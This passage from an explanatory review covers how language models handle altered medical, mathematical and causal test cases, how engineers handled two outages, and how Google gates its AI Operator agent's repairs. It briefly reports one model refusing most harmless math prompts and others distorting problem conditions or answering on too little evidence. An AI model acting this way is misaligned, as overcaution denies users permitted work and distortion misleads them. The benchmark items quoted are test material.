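5. **Decide.** It weighs its first impressions against the evidence and against similar cases from its training. A disease drops out if the patient explicitly lacks an essential symptom. A disease with a matching discriminating finding then beats one with only typical findings.

The evidence score for each disease is a weighted count:

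score = a × matches − b × conflicts − c × missing findings

This kind of count doesn't account for how strongly each finding favours one disease. Under Bayes' rule, one finding that is 20 times as likely under one disease outweighs four findings that are each twice as likely under the other, because those four together favour the other disease by a factor of only 16. The last step partly makes up for this by giving priority to discriminating findings.

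In the example of the 22-year-old, ECR-Agent overturned the first impression of pneumothorax and correctly chose pulmonary embolism. But its published record of the evidence contains errors. It lists a past pneumothorax as a match, although the man in the look-alike case has never had one. It treats the old clot as ruling out pneumothorax, although someone who has had a clot can still have a pneumothorax. It also marks pneumothorax down because the account mentions no scan showing one. The familiar case mentions no scan either, so the same penalty would apply there, where pneumothorax is the correct answer.

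### What the agent gained from each part

ECR-Agent had a baseline accuracy of 69.49%, a trap rate of 33.75% and a robust accuracy of 24.21%. Out of every 100 pairs, it got the familiar case right in about 69. Of those, it was trapped in about 23, got both cases right in 24 and gave a third diagnosis in 22. It was trapped a little less often than GPT-5 and got both cases right more often, but it gave twice as many third diagnoses.

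Chen and colleagues measured the contribution of each part by adding them one at a time, a procedure called an ablation. The trap rate was 43.46% for Qwen3-32B on its own, 38.32% with the reasoning steps, and 33.75% once the agent could also use experience stored from training cases. The last three columns of this table, worked out from the published scores, divide up the pairs in which the familiar case was right:

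| | Familiar case right | Look-alike right | Same diagnosis (trap rate) | Third diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 29.1% | 51.9% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40.3% | 29.5% | 43.5% | 27.1% |
| With the reasoning steps | 55.5% | 35.9% | 38.3% | 25.7% |
| With stored experience too | 69.5% | 34.8% | 33.8% | 31.4% |

With the reasoning steps, the model repeated its diagnosis less often and got more of the look-alikes right, as Chen and colleagues had hoped. Adding the stored experience lowered the trap rate again, but the share of look-alikes the model got right did not rise. Instead, it more often gave a third diagnosis that was correct for neither case. The comparison is imperfect because the full agent got more familiar cases right, which added pairs that may have been harder. Still, the experience seems to have helped mainly by making the agent better at diagnosing these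 49 diseases in general.

The comparison with GPT-5 is also uneven, because the agent had learned from 853 similar cases and the other models had seen none. Chen and colleagues drew these cases from a further set of pairs, which they had made by the same process from different patients. When the agent got a case wrong, GPT-5 acted as a critic and gave it up to three rounds of feedback. The agent stored the reasoning that led to a correct answer.

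Familiarity with DDXPlus can help a lot. Fansi Tchango and colleagues trained two much simpler systems on it, which correctly predicted the simulated disease for 97% and 99% of patients. Those patients were not filtered for close rivals, but the result suggests that part of the task is learning how DDXPlus pairs findings with diseases. A fairer test would give GPT-5 the same 853 cases as examples. As with the doctors' compare-and-contrast exercise, the agent's training covered the same diseases as the test, so it is unknown whether the agent would do better on a disease it had not practised.

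Without the stored experience, the agent had about the same baseline accuracy as GPT-5 and a trap rate more than 13 points lower. This comparison is the better evidence for the method, although the agent could search medical databases and GPT-5 could not.

Chen and colleagues also claim that systems in which several copies of a model debate a case amplify the bias, but their figures do not support this. The two such systems they tested had trap rates of 40% and 42%, slightly below the single model's 43%. Accuracy on the familiar cases did fall, from 40% to about 30%.

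### Do strong expectations explain the errors?

Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to priors, meaning what a model expects before it considers the details of the case. They say a capable model has learned the usual patterns so well that it filters out a finding that doesn't fit. In the familiar case, by their description, the statistics favour the correct diagnosis.

MedEinst's filter casts doubt on this explanation. It kept only patients for whom the DDXPlus scores barely distinguished the true disease from its rival. Those scores are based on everything in the patient's record, including the discriminating finding. If they are right, the two diseases are almost equally likely even in the familiar case, which could be one reason GPT-5 got only 54% of the familiar cases right.

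But the scores may be wrong. Fansi Tchango and colleagues print the full record of a 79-year-old woman whose simulated disease is pneumothorax, and the program gave pneumothorax 0.060, the lowest score of the seven diseases on her list. They also raised the rates of rare diseases and lowered those of very common ones, to keep a few diseases from dominating the collection. A language model trained on ordinary medical text could therefore strongly favor one disease where the DDXPlus scores favor none. The filter neither rules out the explanation nor supports it.

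A simple way to test whether a model's expectation causes the error would be to delete the changed line. If the model still diagnosed the 22-year-old with a pneumothorax without that line, and kept that diagnosis when told about the clot, its expectation would be a plausible cause. Luchins could show that practice caused the errors in his water-jar problems because he also tested people who had not practised. MedEinst has no such comparison, so its trap rate measures how often a changed finding fails to change the answer, whatever the reason.

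In more than a third of GPT-5's errors, its written reasoning never mentioned the altered finding. In the others, GPT-5 mentioned the finding but gave it too little weight, or invented a way to fit it to the old diagnosis. GPT-5 itself sorted the errors into these types, and human experts checked some of them. A model may omit the finding because of a strong expectation, or because it fails to pick out one line from a long list.

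### Larger and newer models

Chen and colleagues also conclude that scale makes the effect worse, but their results are mixed. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest baseline accuracy of the models tested, and their trap rates were 52% and 61%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same generation, had one of the lowest trap rates, 43%. The companies have not published the sizes of these models, and all three now have successors. In the Qwen3 family, whose sizes are public, the trap rate fell from 54% at 14 billion parameters to 43% at 32 billion, and was also 43% at 235 billion.

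The two Lingshu models, built for medicine, each got the look-alike right about 22% of the time when they had the familiar case right. Their trap rates, 37% for the smaller model and 54% for the larger, seem to fit the claim better, but the larger model repeated its first diagnosis more often because it gave fewer diagnoses that matched neither case.

By this measure, nine of the ten general-purpose models got between 26% and 29% of the look-alikes right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 20%. This supports the more modest claim that larger models were no better at these look-alikes. The scores are oddly close for such different models, possibly because only some of the altered cases point clearly to the new diagnosis.

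On an earlier medical test, larger models generally did better within the Claude, Gemini and OpenAI families, though not within the Llama family. The test, introduced in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025), has 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar cue suggests an answer that another detail makes wrong. In one, a patient takes a drug that prevents clotting, which suggests a bleed in the brain, but the patient was born without a brain. The best model scored 52%, while five physicians averaged 66%. The models dated from January 2025 or earlier.

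Kim and colleagues' questions have two advantages over MedEinst. They come with a human score, and in some of them the contrary detail makes the tempting answer impossible, so nobody has to weigh two plausible diseases. But the questions are not paired, so a model that gets one wrong may not have known the answer to the ordinary version either.

The closest comparison for newer models is *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026), a set of 217 paired cases about mothers, babies and children. It follows the design of MedEinst, but a medical team wrote every case by hand. *MamaBench* reports trap rates of 25.6% for GPT-5.4 and 25.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It counts every wrong answer on the altered case as a trap, including diagnoses that are correct for neither case. Under that rule, GPT-5's trap rate on MedEinst would be about 71%.

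Most of the fall from 71% to 26% probably comes from the change of test rather than from better models. GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-5, had a trap rate of only 40% on MamaBench when it could look up reference texts, so MamaBench's handwritten pairs must be easier or clearer than those in MedEinst. The newer GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-4o on MamaBench, and Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that scale reduces the problem. Their models come from several companies and differ in much more than size, so this conclusion is no firmer than the opposite one in MedEinst.

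Adewuyi and colleagues also found that when a model looks up reference passages, an ordinary search returns nearly the same ones for both cases in a pair because the cases are so similar. They tried searching separately for any finding the first search had missed, asking how that finding changes the treatment, and gave the model instructions aimed at common errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6's trap rate fell to 20.3%, a difference of about ten pairs.

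Using pairs of real patients avoids the question of whether an edit has changed the diagnosis. In *SUP-MIMIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched intensive-care records for pairs of patients with similar values on the measurements most relevant to a disease, where only one patient had the disease. Models had to classify each patient as having the disease or not. GPT-4o classified 68% of individual patients correctly, but got both patients right in only 37% of pairs. Llama 3.3-70B got both right in 20% of pairs, below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each patient. These are older models, and because two real patients differ in many ways, a failure doesn't show which finding a model missed.

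All of these tests require an answer, while a careful doctor might say that the findings are inconclusive. Models often seem to answer anyway. When Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 500 exam questions in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, five leading models still chose one of the remaining options 55% to 81% of the time. Prompts that stressed safety reduced the rate but did not eliminate the problem.

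In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, some from 2026, on 1,050 published case reports, revealing the findings in each case one at a time and letting the model choose when to give its diagnosis. Three other models had marked the point in each case at which the findings were enough to exclude every alternative. The smallest model answered before that point in 99% of cases. Larger and newer models answered too early less often, but sometimes kept waiting after they had enough evidence, or never answered. Switching on extended reasoning in seven of the models did not help, and all seven answered too early in at least 94% of cases.

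Missing knowledge does not seem to be the main reason. In cases where a model was still waiting when the evidence became sufficient, it gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86%, depending on the model. Strong misleading findings still lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points compared with weak ones. In cases where a model had originally answered too early, making it wait until the marked point raised accuracy by 30 to 48 percentage points.

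## Mathematics and causal reasoning tests altered so that a practised method fails

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems to test whether language models detect when a method they have learned no longer works. These problems have provable answers, whereas doctors can disagree about whether an edit to a patient's history should change the diagnosis.

The problems come from MATH, a popular collection based on American high school competitions. Twelve PhD students took 279 of its hardest problems and wrote two altered versions of each. The original method still solves the first version but not the second. In both versions, the students changed the answer while altering the problem as little as possible, so a model would gain nothing from having memorised the original answer.

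### One problem altered in two ways

One of the original problems is to find the range of a function, meaning all the values that y can take:

y = (x² + 3x + 2) / (x + 1)

The numerator factors into (x + 1)(x + 2), so the fraction simplifies to y = x + 2. The original fraction has no value at x = −1, where x + 2 would be 1, so y can be any number except 1.

In the first altered version the denominator is x + 2. The same steps give y = x + 1 and rule out only −1. (A figure in the paper gives the two excluded values as −1 and −2, which are the values excluded for x, not y.)

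In the second version the denominator is x, and nothing cancels:

y = x + 3 + 2/x

When x is positive, x + 2/x is smallest at x = √2, where it equals 2√2. So y is at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83. When x is negative, y is at most 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17, and no value in between is possible. GPT-4o kept to the old steps. It considered very large x, excluded the point where the denominator is zero, and answered that y can be any number except 0, even though y is 0 when x is −1.

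### Telling fragility from misuse of a method

A model may fail on an altered problem because it handles almost any change badly, perhaps having memorised the original. Such a model should score lower even on an altered version where the learned method still works. A model that misuses the method should lose marks mainly on the version where the method fails.

| | Original problems | Altered, old method works | Altered, old method fails |
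|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

All 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested did worse on problems changed so that the old method failed than on problems changed so that it still worked. The scores of o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did not drop when the old method still worked, but fell 16 points when it failed. GPT-4o lost 5 points when the method still worked and another 23 when it failed.

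Misuse of the old method does not explain all of the second drop, because the students also had to make that version harder. Finding the lowest value of x + 2/x takes more skill than cancelling a factor, and a model could fail at it without having seen the original problem. To separate the two explanations, MATH-Perturb would need a counterpart to Luchins's unpractised group, such as a set of equally hard problems that do not resemble familiar ones.

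### What the wrong answers looked like

Huang and colleagues found more direct evidence by inspecting 20 errors. Models sometimes assumed the original conditions still held, or applied the original technique without checking whether it was suitable. The researchers estimated that such mistakes made up 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. They expect these mistakes to become the main obstacle for stronger models, which make fewer mistakes of other kinds.

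These percentages are shares of each model's failures, so they do not mean that the stronger model misused methods more often. o1-mini failed the second version of 56 problems after solving at least one of the easier versions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 115. The estimates therefore imply that o1-mini misused a method on about 22 problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 29. Because so few errors were inspected, the difference could be due to chance.

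Claude 3.5 Sonnet made one of its errors on a problem about ten people at a round table. In the original version, three of them are chosen at random, and the probability that they sit side by side is 1/12. In the altered version, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. This requires the second speaker to be in the middle, which happens in a third of the cases where the three sit together, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noted the order but reduced the condition to all three sitting together, and answered 1/12. In 20 further attempts it solved the problem half the time, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind, so it could find the right method, but not reliably.

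For 15 of the 18 models, repeating the original answer like this accounted for less than 10% of the errors on the second versions. The trap rate in MedEinst counts only repeats of the old diagnosis. A similar count in mathematics would miss much of the misuse of old methods, because an old method applied to a new problem often gives a new wrong answer, such as "any number except 0".

Huang and colleagues also gave models the original problem with its worked solution before the altered one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 58% to 83% on the first versions and from 39% to 49% on the second. o1-mini's score on the second versions did not change, because it solved 24 problems it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved. Some of these changes would probably occur on any repeat attempt, since models do not always give the same answer twice. Still, the results suggest that a familiar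 example can supply useful knowledge and also mislead.

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes models that rewrite a problem's conditions to suit the method they know. In an altered version of the Fibonacci puzzle about breeding rabbits, a model changed "permanently infertile" to "temporarily infertile" and then solved the standard puzzle.

### Later tests and newer models

The ordinary MATH problems no longer separate the best models. By January 2026, three models had scored at least 96% on a 500-problem subset, and Vals AI has stopped testing new releases on it, according to the company's *MATH 500* (2026). Researchers still use the altered problems. For example, *Seirênes* (2026) includes them in its tests of a training method that exposes models to distracting information.

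*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated the work that the PhD students had done by hand. A language model turns each problem into a template, a generator of new inputs and a program that computes the answer. Some of the new problems keep the original computation and others change it. The paper tested 16 models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Average accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition, fell from 84.5% to 70.3% when only the inputs and wording changed. Accuracy did not fall on GSM8K, a well-known set of easy problems, and barely changed on a less widely circulated set of hard problems. Cheng and colleagues conclude that familiarity with specific AIME problems had inflated the models' scores. In two examples, a model reused a feature of the original solution that did not hold for the new inputs. New inputs alone can therefore lead a model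 to misuse what it has learned, even when the overall method still works.

When the computation itself changed, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 58.6%. This drop is weaker evidence of misuse, because Cheng and colleagues wanted harder problems and used a model to pick the hardest of up to five candidates for each original. There were also only 14 original problems.

The leading models of early 2026 coped well with changes to how a problem looks. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which rearranges the text of AIME problems, GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. An open model, Qwen3-30B, lost 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so its score is a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

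Rewording a problem can lower accuracy more than rearranging it. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) tested 12 models on computing problems before and after AI systems had repeatedly rewritten them to make them harder. On the class of problems with known fast methods, average accuracy fell from 86.0% to 56.4%. The paper links the largest drops to the removal of textbook phrasing. A model that depends on such phrasing can fail to recognise a problem it knows how to solve, which is the opposite mistake to using a familiar method where it doesn't apply.

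### Pearl's three levels of causal questions

Choosing a remedy means predicting what an action will do, and mathematics problems don't test that. The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose 200 patients have the same cough, half from a bacterial infection and half from a viral one. Doctors gave an antibiotic mostly to the patients with bacterial infections, and a week later these numbers had recovered:

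| | With the antibiotic | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterial | 60 of 80 (75%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Viral | 18 of 20 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| All patients | 78 of 100 (78%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

**Association** concerns what tends to occur together. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses P(y | x) for the probability of y among cases where x is observed. In this example, 78% of patients who took the antibiotic recovered, compared with 80% of those who did not. The antibiotic looks useless because doctors gave it mainly to patients with the more serious infection.

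**Intervention** concerns what would happen if someone acted. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets x, regardless of what would normally determine x. If every patient took the antibiotic, 75% of one group and 90% of the other would recover, which averages to 82.5% because the groups are equal in size. If nobody took it, the average would be 65%. This calculation assumes that, among patients with the same infection, those who took the antibiotic were otherwise similar to those who did not. The antibiotic makes no difference for a patient known to have a viral infection, but a doctor cannot tell from the cough alone that the infection is viral.

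**Counterfactual** questions are about how a past case would have turned out if something had been different. For example, would an antibiotic have worked for a patient with a bacterial infection who took none and did not recover? Suppose 75% of patients with this infection recover with the antibiotic and 40% recover without it. If the antibiotic never prevents a recovery, it makes the difference for 75% − 40% = 35% of patients. They are all among the 60% who fail to recover without it, so the probability that it would have worked for this patient is 35/60, or 58%. If the antibiotic sometimes prevents a recovery, the probability could be anything from 58% to 100%.

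Even a perfect trial of the antibiotic would not narrow that range, because no patient can both take it and not take it. *RAudit* (2026) cites a general theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues that data from one level are not enough to answer questions at the next. Calling a condition the root cause of an outage is a third-level claim, because it implies that the outage would not have happened if someone had acted on that condition earlier.

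### Corr2Cause and CLadder

Two benchmarks from 2023 tested whether language models could handle such questions. In Corr2Cause, which Jin, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, the model is given a list of correlations and has to decide whether a causal claim follows. Suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, and no other variables are involved. C cannot cause both, and neither A nor B can affect the other through C, because in each case A and B would correlate. So A and B must both be causes of C.

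Most models did little better than chance. Jin and colleagues then trained some of them further on examples from the benchmark. These fine-tuned models did well on questions with familiar wording but failed when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the sentences. The same reasoning still led to the right answer after these changes, so the models were generally fragile and had not learned a method they could use on differently worded questions.

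CLadder, by another team led by Jin, has about 10,000 questions across Pearl's three levels. Each question states which variables affect which and gives the relevant probabilities, as the table above does for the antibiotic. The model has to choose the right calculation and carry it out. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that even leading models made systematic errors on the intervention and counterfactual questions. It calls the test closed because each question contains all the information needed to answer it.

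Newer tests can use more natural language and still supply the facts. One question in *METER* (2026) is about a procedure that opens a blocked heart artery. The model has to use causal rules established in the passage to infer that the procedure clears the blockage and so restores blood flow.

### Questions with a misleading cue

Some recent benchmarks include deliberate traps. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) introduces CausalT3, in which a model reads a short story and judges whether a causal claim about it is valid. Some claims are sound, and others rest on an error such as ignoring why doctors gave a drug to some patients and not others. The sound claims expose a model that rejects everything. *CausalT5k* (2026) labels 18 types of case and tests for "rung collapse", in which a model answers a question about an intervention using only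 an association. Someone who concluded from the bottom row of the antibiotic table that the drug does not work would make this mistake.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with everyday decisions, which are less formal than Pearl's questions but also depend on what an action would achieve. The best-known example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there to be washed.

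Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of such questions. In one version an unstated condition rules out the tempting option, and in the other a small edit removes the condition. Replacing a couch with a lamp, for instance, makes it possible to carry the thing by hand. This table shows how often models chose the option that the condition would require:

| | When the condition applied (correct) | When it did not (wrong) |
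|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

The human figures are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the raters mostly agreed. The models' more common error was to act on a condition that did not apply, but they also did badly on questions like the car wash, where something has to be brought along. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in only 47% of its answers to these questions.

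In a separate experiment with seven open models, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving is right at every distance, but six of the models favoured walking at short distances and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their preference for walking fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, but was shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount. In terms of Bayes' rule, the models treated the need for the car as evidence with a fixed likelihood ratio, which a strong enough prior expectation could outweigh, although that need alone should have determined the answer.

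Telling models to think harder did not help much. Li and colleagues tried three prompts, including one to list the conditions that had to hold, on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model improved results significantly, by about 4 percentage points. A further prompt, to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing, made DeepSeek R1 wrongly act on an absent condition 31 points more often and brought no gain when the condition was real.

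These questions require more than CLadder's because the model has to notice a relevant fact that nobody has stated. But that fact is common knowledge, such as that a car wash needs a car, so the model doesn't have to investigate anything. An agent sending someone to the nearest pharmacy, by contrast, has to find out whether it stocks the drug. A high score on any of these tests is evidence that a model can reason from the facts it has, but little evidence of whether it would look for one it lacks. In the medical test by Feng and colleagues, models often gave a diagnosis before they had seen enough findings, which suggests that a model can have one ability without the other. The experiments with simulated organisms go further by making agents gather the evidence themselves.

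## Two outages and the practice of acting before the cause is known

During an outage, engineers have to look for evidence while the damage grows. In 2012, engineers at the American stockbroker Knight Capital applied a standard remedy to a runaway trading system and made the problem worse. In 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, at first mistook a fault in their own systems for an attack. Even so, many engineers learn to act before they know the cause, and this is often the right choice.

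### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault that lasted about 45 minutes cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports the findings of an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to fill customers' orders by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a scheme for small investors, and Knight wrote new code to take part. Orders for the scheme carried a flag, a yes-or-no setting that determines which code runs. Knight reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted its code.

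Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of SMARS and did not test Power Peg again. If anything switched it on after that, it would send orders without stopping.

SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight began installing the new code on 27 July 2012, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work. On seven servers the flag now ran the new code, but on the eighth it still started Power Peg.

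After the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own.

The trouble had started on the new code's first day of use, so the code was an obvious suspect. Knight's engineers removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Flagged orders kept arriving and now triggered Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC order does not give the time of the removal or estimate how much of the loss it caused.

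Returning to an earlier version of a program, called a rollback, often works after a faulty release because the earlier version ran without trouble. But Knight's old code had run without trouble only because no orders were using the flag, and orders were still using it after the new code was removed. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how software teams respond to incidents, describes how a rollback may also not be enough because it does not restore all of a system's stored data.

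Two pieces of evidence could have shown the engineers that the new code was not to blame. First, the runaway orders came from the one server that did not have the new code, whereas faulty new code would have caused trouble on the seven that did. Second, from about 8:01 that morning, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts. Staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody used them to diagnose the fault after the market opened.

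Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing in Knight's systems stopped trading when an account passed its limit. Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The root cause was arguably the decision to leave Power Peg on the servers in 2003. The SEC also found that Knight had responded too narrowly to earlier incidents. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake. It made changes to prevent that error but did not consider whether its controls could stop other erroneous orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

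### Cloudflare and the attack that never happened

Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 began with a change to database permissions. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

One of Cloudflare's products estimates whether a visitor to a website is a person or an automated program. It uses a file listing the features, or traits of each request, that its model uses. A database query produces a new version of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network. After the change in permissions, the query returned many features more than once, and the file grew from about 60 features to more than the software's limit of 200. The software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

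| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers changed the database permissions |
| 11:20 to 11:28 | Errors began (Cloudflare gives both times) |
| 11:32 to 13:05 | Engineers investigated a storage service called Workers KV, adjusting traffic and limiting accounts |
| 13:05 | They routed two services around the failing software, which reduced the impact |
| 13:37 | They were confident that the file was the trigger and worked on restoring an older version |
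| 14:24 | They stopped the production of new files and saw the older version work in a test |
| 14:30 | They had installed the older file everywhere, and most services recovered |
| 17:06 | All services were working normally |

The network kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare was updating its database gradually, so the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part that already had the new permissions. Every five minutes the network could receive either a good file or a bad one. Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it ran on outside systems that did not depend on Cloudflare. This was a coincidence, but some engineers took it as a sign that someone was attacking both the network and the page.

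Cloudflare had recently faced a series of large attacks, and engineers worried in their internal chat that this was another. Availability bias may have played a part, but the suspicion was reasonable on the evidence the team had, since the recent attacks made a new one more likely. A closer look at the timing might have weakened it, because an attacker would have no reason to start and stop in step with a file that changed every five minutes.

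Cloudflare does not say why the engineers were confident at 13:37 that the file was responsible. By 14:24 they had traced the errors to the software that read the file and had seen service recover with an older version of the file. Changing the file would not have stopped an attack, so the recovery was strong evidence that the cause was internal.

Restoring an earlier version worked here, partly because the engineers also stopped the database from producing more bad files. They tested the old file before installing it everywhere. The recovery still caused some trouble, since a backlog of login attempts overloaded Cloudflare's control panel between 14:40 and 15:30.

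### Why engineers restore service first

Site reliability engineers keep large computer services running. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter in Google's handbook for these engineers, warns against looking for the root cause first in a major outage: "Ignore that instinct!" It says engineers should first get the system working as well as they can, for example by moving traffic away from failing servers, and save logs and other evidence for later.

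Mace (2020) makes the fullest argument for this practice in *Generic mitigations*. An outage does the most harm while users are affected, and diagnosis is hard to speed up. Mace therefore argues that a company should prepare a few remedies that work against many different faults, such as rollbacks, extra servers, moving traffic elsewhere or blocking a user whose requests cause crashes. Engineers can use these "generic mitigations" without fully understanding the fault.

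A simple calculation shows how much time this can save. Suppose that a generic mitigation takes t minutes to try and ends the outage with probability q. If it fails, the engineers need D minutes to find and fix the cause. Trying the mitigation first leads to an expected outage of t + (1−q)D minutes, compared with D minutes for diagnosing first. Trying it first is therefore faster when

t < qD

If the mitigation takes 5 minutes and diagnosis takes 30, acting first shortens the expected outage when the mitigation works more than one time in six. If it works 60% of the time, the expected outage falls from 30 minutes to 17.

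This assumes that a failed attempt does no harm. Let h be the harm from a failed attempt, measured in extra minutes of outage. The condition becomes

t + (1−q)h < qD

With the same numbers, acting first is better only if h is below 32.5 minutes. A remedy that usually works can still be a bad first choice if it occasionally makes the outage much worse.

Cloudflare's engineers gained from acting early. At 13:05, half an hour before they were confident of the cause, they reduced the damage by routing two services around the failing software to an older version. The older version also had the fault, but the effects there were milder. Their earlier attempts to relieve Workers KV had not solved the problem, because the fault that made it fail was elsewhere.

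Incident records also show that the first response is seldom a permanent repair. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers at Microsoft ended only 7.6% of the incidents it examined by fixing code. They used rollbacks for 15.2% and improvised measures for 22.4%, while 19.7% ended without intervention. The study also found that the same symptom could have several causes, so waiting to be certain of the cause could have prolonged many of these incidents.

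Incidents that end on their own can mislead anyone learning from experience. If an engineer restarts a service just before it would have recovered anyway, the restart looks like a cure, and the engineer may use it more readily the next time similar symptoms appear.

### When acting first is sound

Acting before the cause is known makes most sense when delay does serious harm, the action is easy to reverse, and it is safe under every plausible cause. If a wrong guess does little harm, checking first has little value, according to the earlier calculation for perfect checks. If engineers can reverse the action, the harm is limited to what happens before they do.

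Delay was certainly costly for Knight. Its loss averaged more than $10 million for each minute of the fault. But its engineers chose an action that was unsafe:

| | If the new code was faulty | If one server lacked the new code (the actual cause) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the new code from seven servers | Removes the fault but exposes Power Peg | Exposes Power Peg on seven more servers |
| Copy the new code to the eighth server | Spreads the fault | Stops the runaway orders |
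| Disconnect SMARS from the market | Stops the orders | Stops the orders |

Even if the engineers had been right about the new code, removing it would have exposed Power Peg to orders with the flag. They could reinstall the code later, but they could not easily reverse the trades made in the meantime. Disconnecting SMARS would have turned away customers' business, but it would have stopped new losses from erroneous orders whether or not the new code was at fault. It would also have given the engineers time to find the faulty server.

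It is hard to know whether an action is safe under every plausible cause. Mace warns that many teams believe their rollbacks are safe and learn otherwise during an outage. Moving traffic can fail too. If a new release is causing the errors and is still rolling out, the errors will reappear when it reaches the servers that received the traffic. Engineers who act before finding the exact cause therefore still need at least a rough idea of the kind of fault.

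During a YouTube outage in 2016, Google engineers tried to reduce the load on the failing system, but the risky procedure they used set off a chain of further failures, according to Walcer, Guliani and colleagues in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*. They concluded that a remedy should carry no more risk than the severity of the outage justifies. Surfing Complexity's *You can’t judge risk in hindsight* (2024) objects that an action's risk cannot be judged by how it turned out. This is fair, because the engineers had to choose without knowing the result. Practice is more useful, since it can reveal a dangerous remedy before an emergency, and Walcer and colleagues recommend it too. But a test of Knight's rollback would have helped only if it had included orders with the flag set.

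Acting first can also destroy evidence. For instance, restarting a program clears its memory, which may hold information that distinguishes one possible cause from another. But a failed remedy also provides evidence, because if rolling back a release does not restore service, the release is less likely to be the only cause.

### How Google and Meta use AI agents

Google has built an agent called AI Operator that responds to alerts, investigates several possible causes at once and chooses a repair. According to *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, the agent can repair minor incidents without approval, but an engineer must approve critical operations.

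AI Operator cannot change Google's systems directly. It sends each proposed repair to a separate control system, which confirms that an incident is open, checks for conflicting actions and does a dry run, predicting the repair's effects without making the change. If the risk looks too high, a human must decide. For example, moving traffic away from a group of servers may be safe at most times but dangerous when demand in the region peaks.

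These checks mainly test whether an action is safe, which matters even when the diagnosis is wrong. After a repair, AI Operator waits to see whether the alert clears and investigates again if it does not. This catches repairs that plainly fail, but it may miss a repair that only hides the symptoms, or credit one that coincided with a natural recovery. Google grades the agent against human responses, including records of the repairs that engineers applied, so such mistakes could also enter the grading. Human experts verify the most trusted records, which should make these mistakes less common there.

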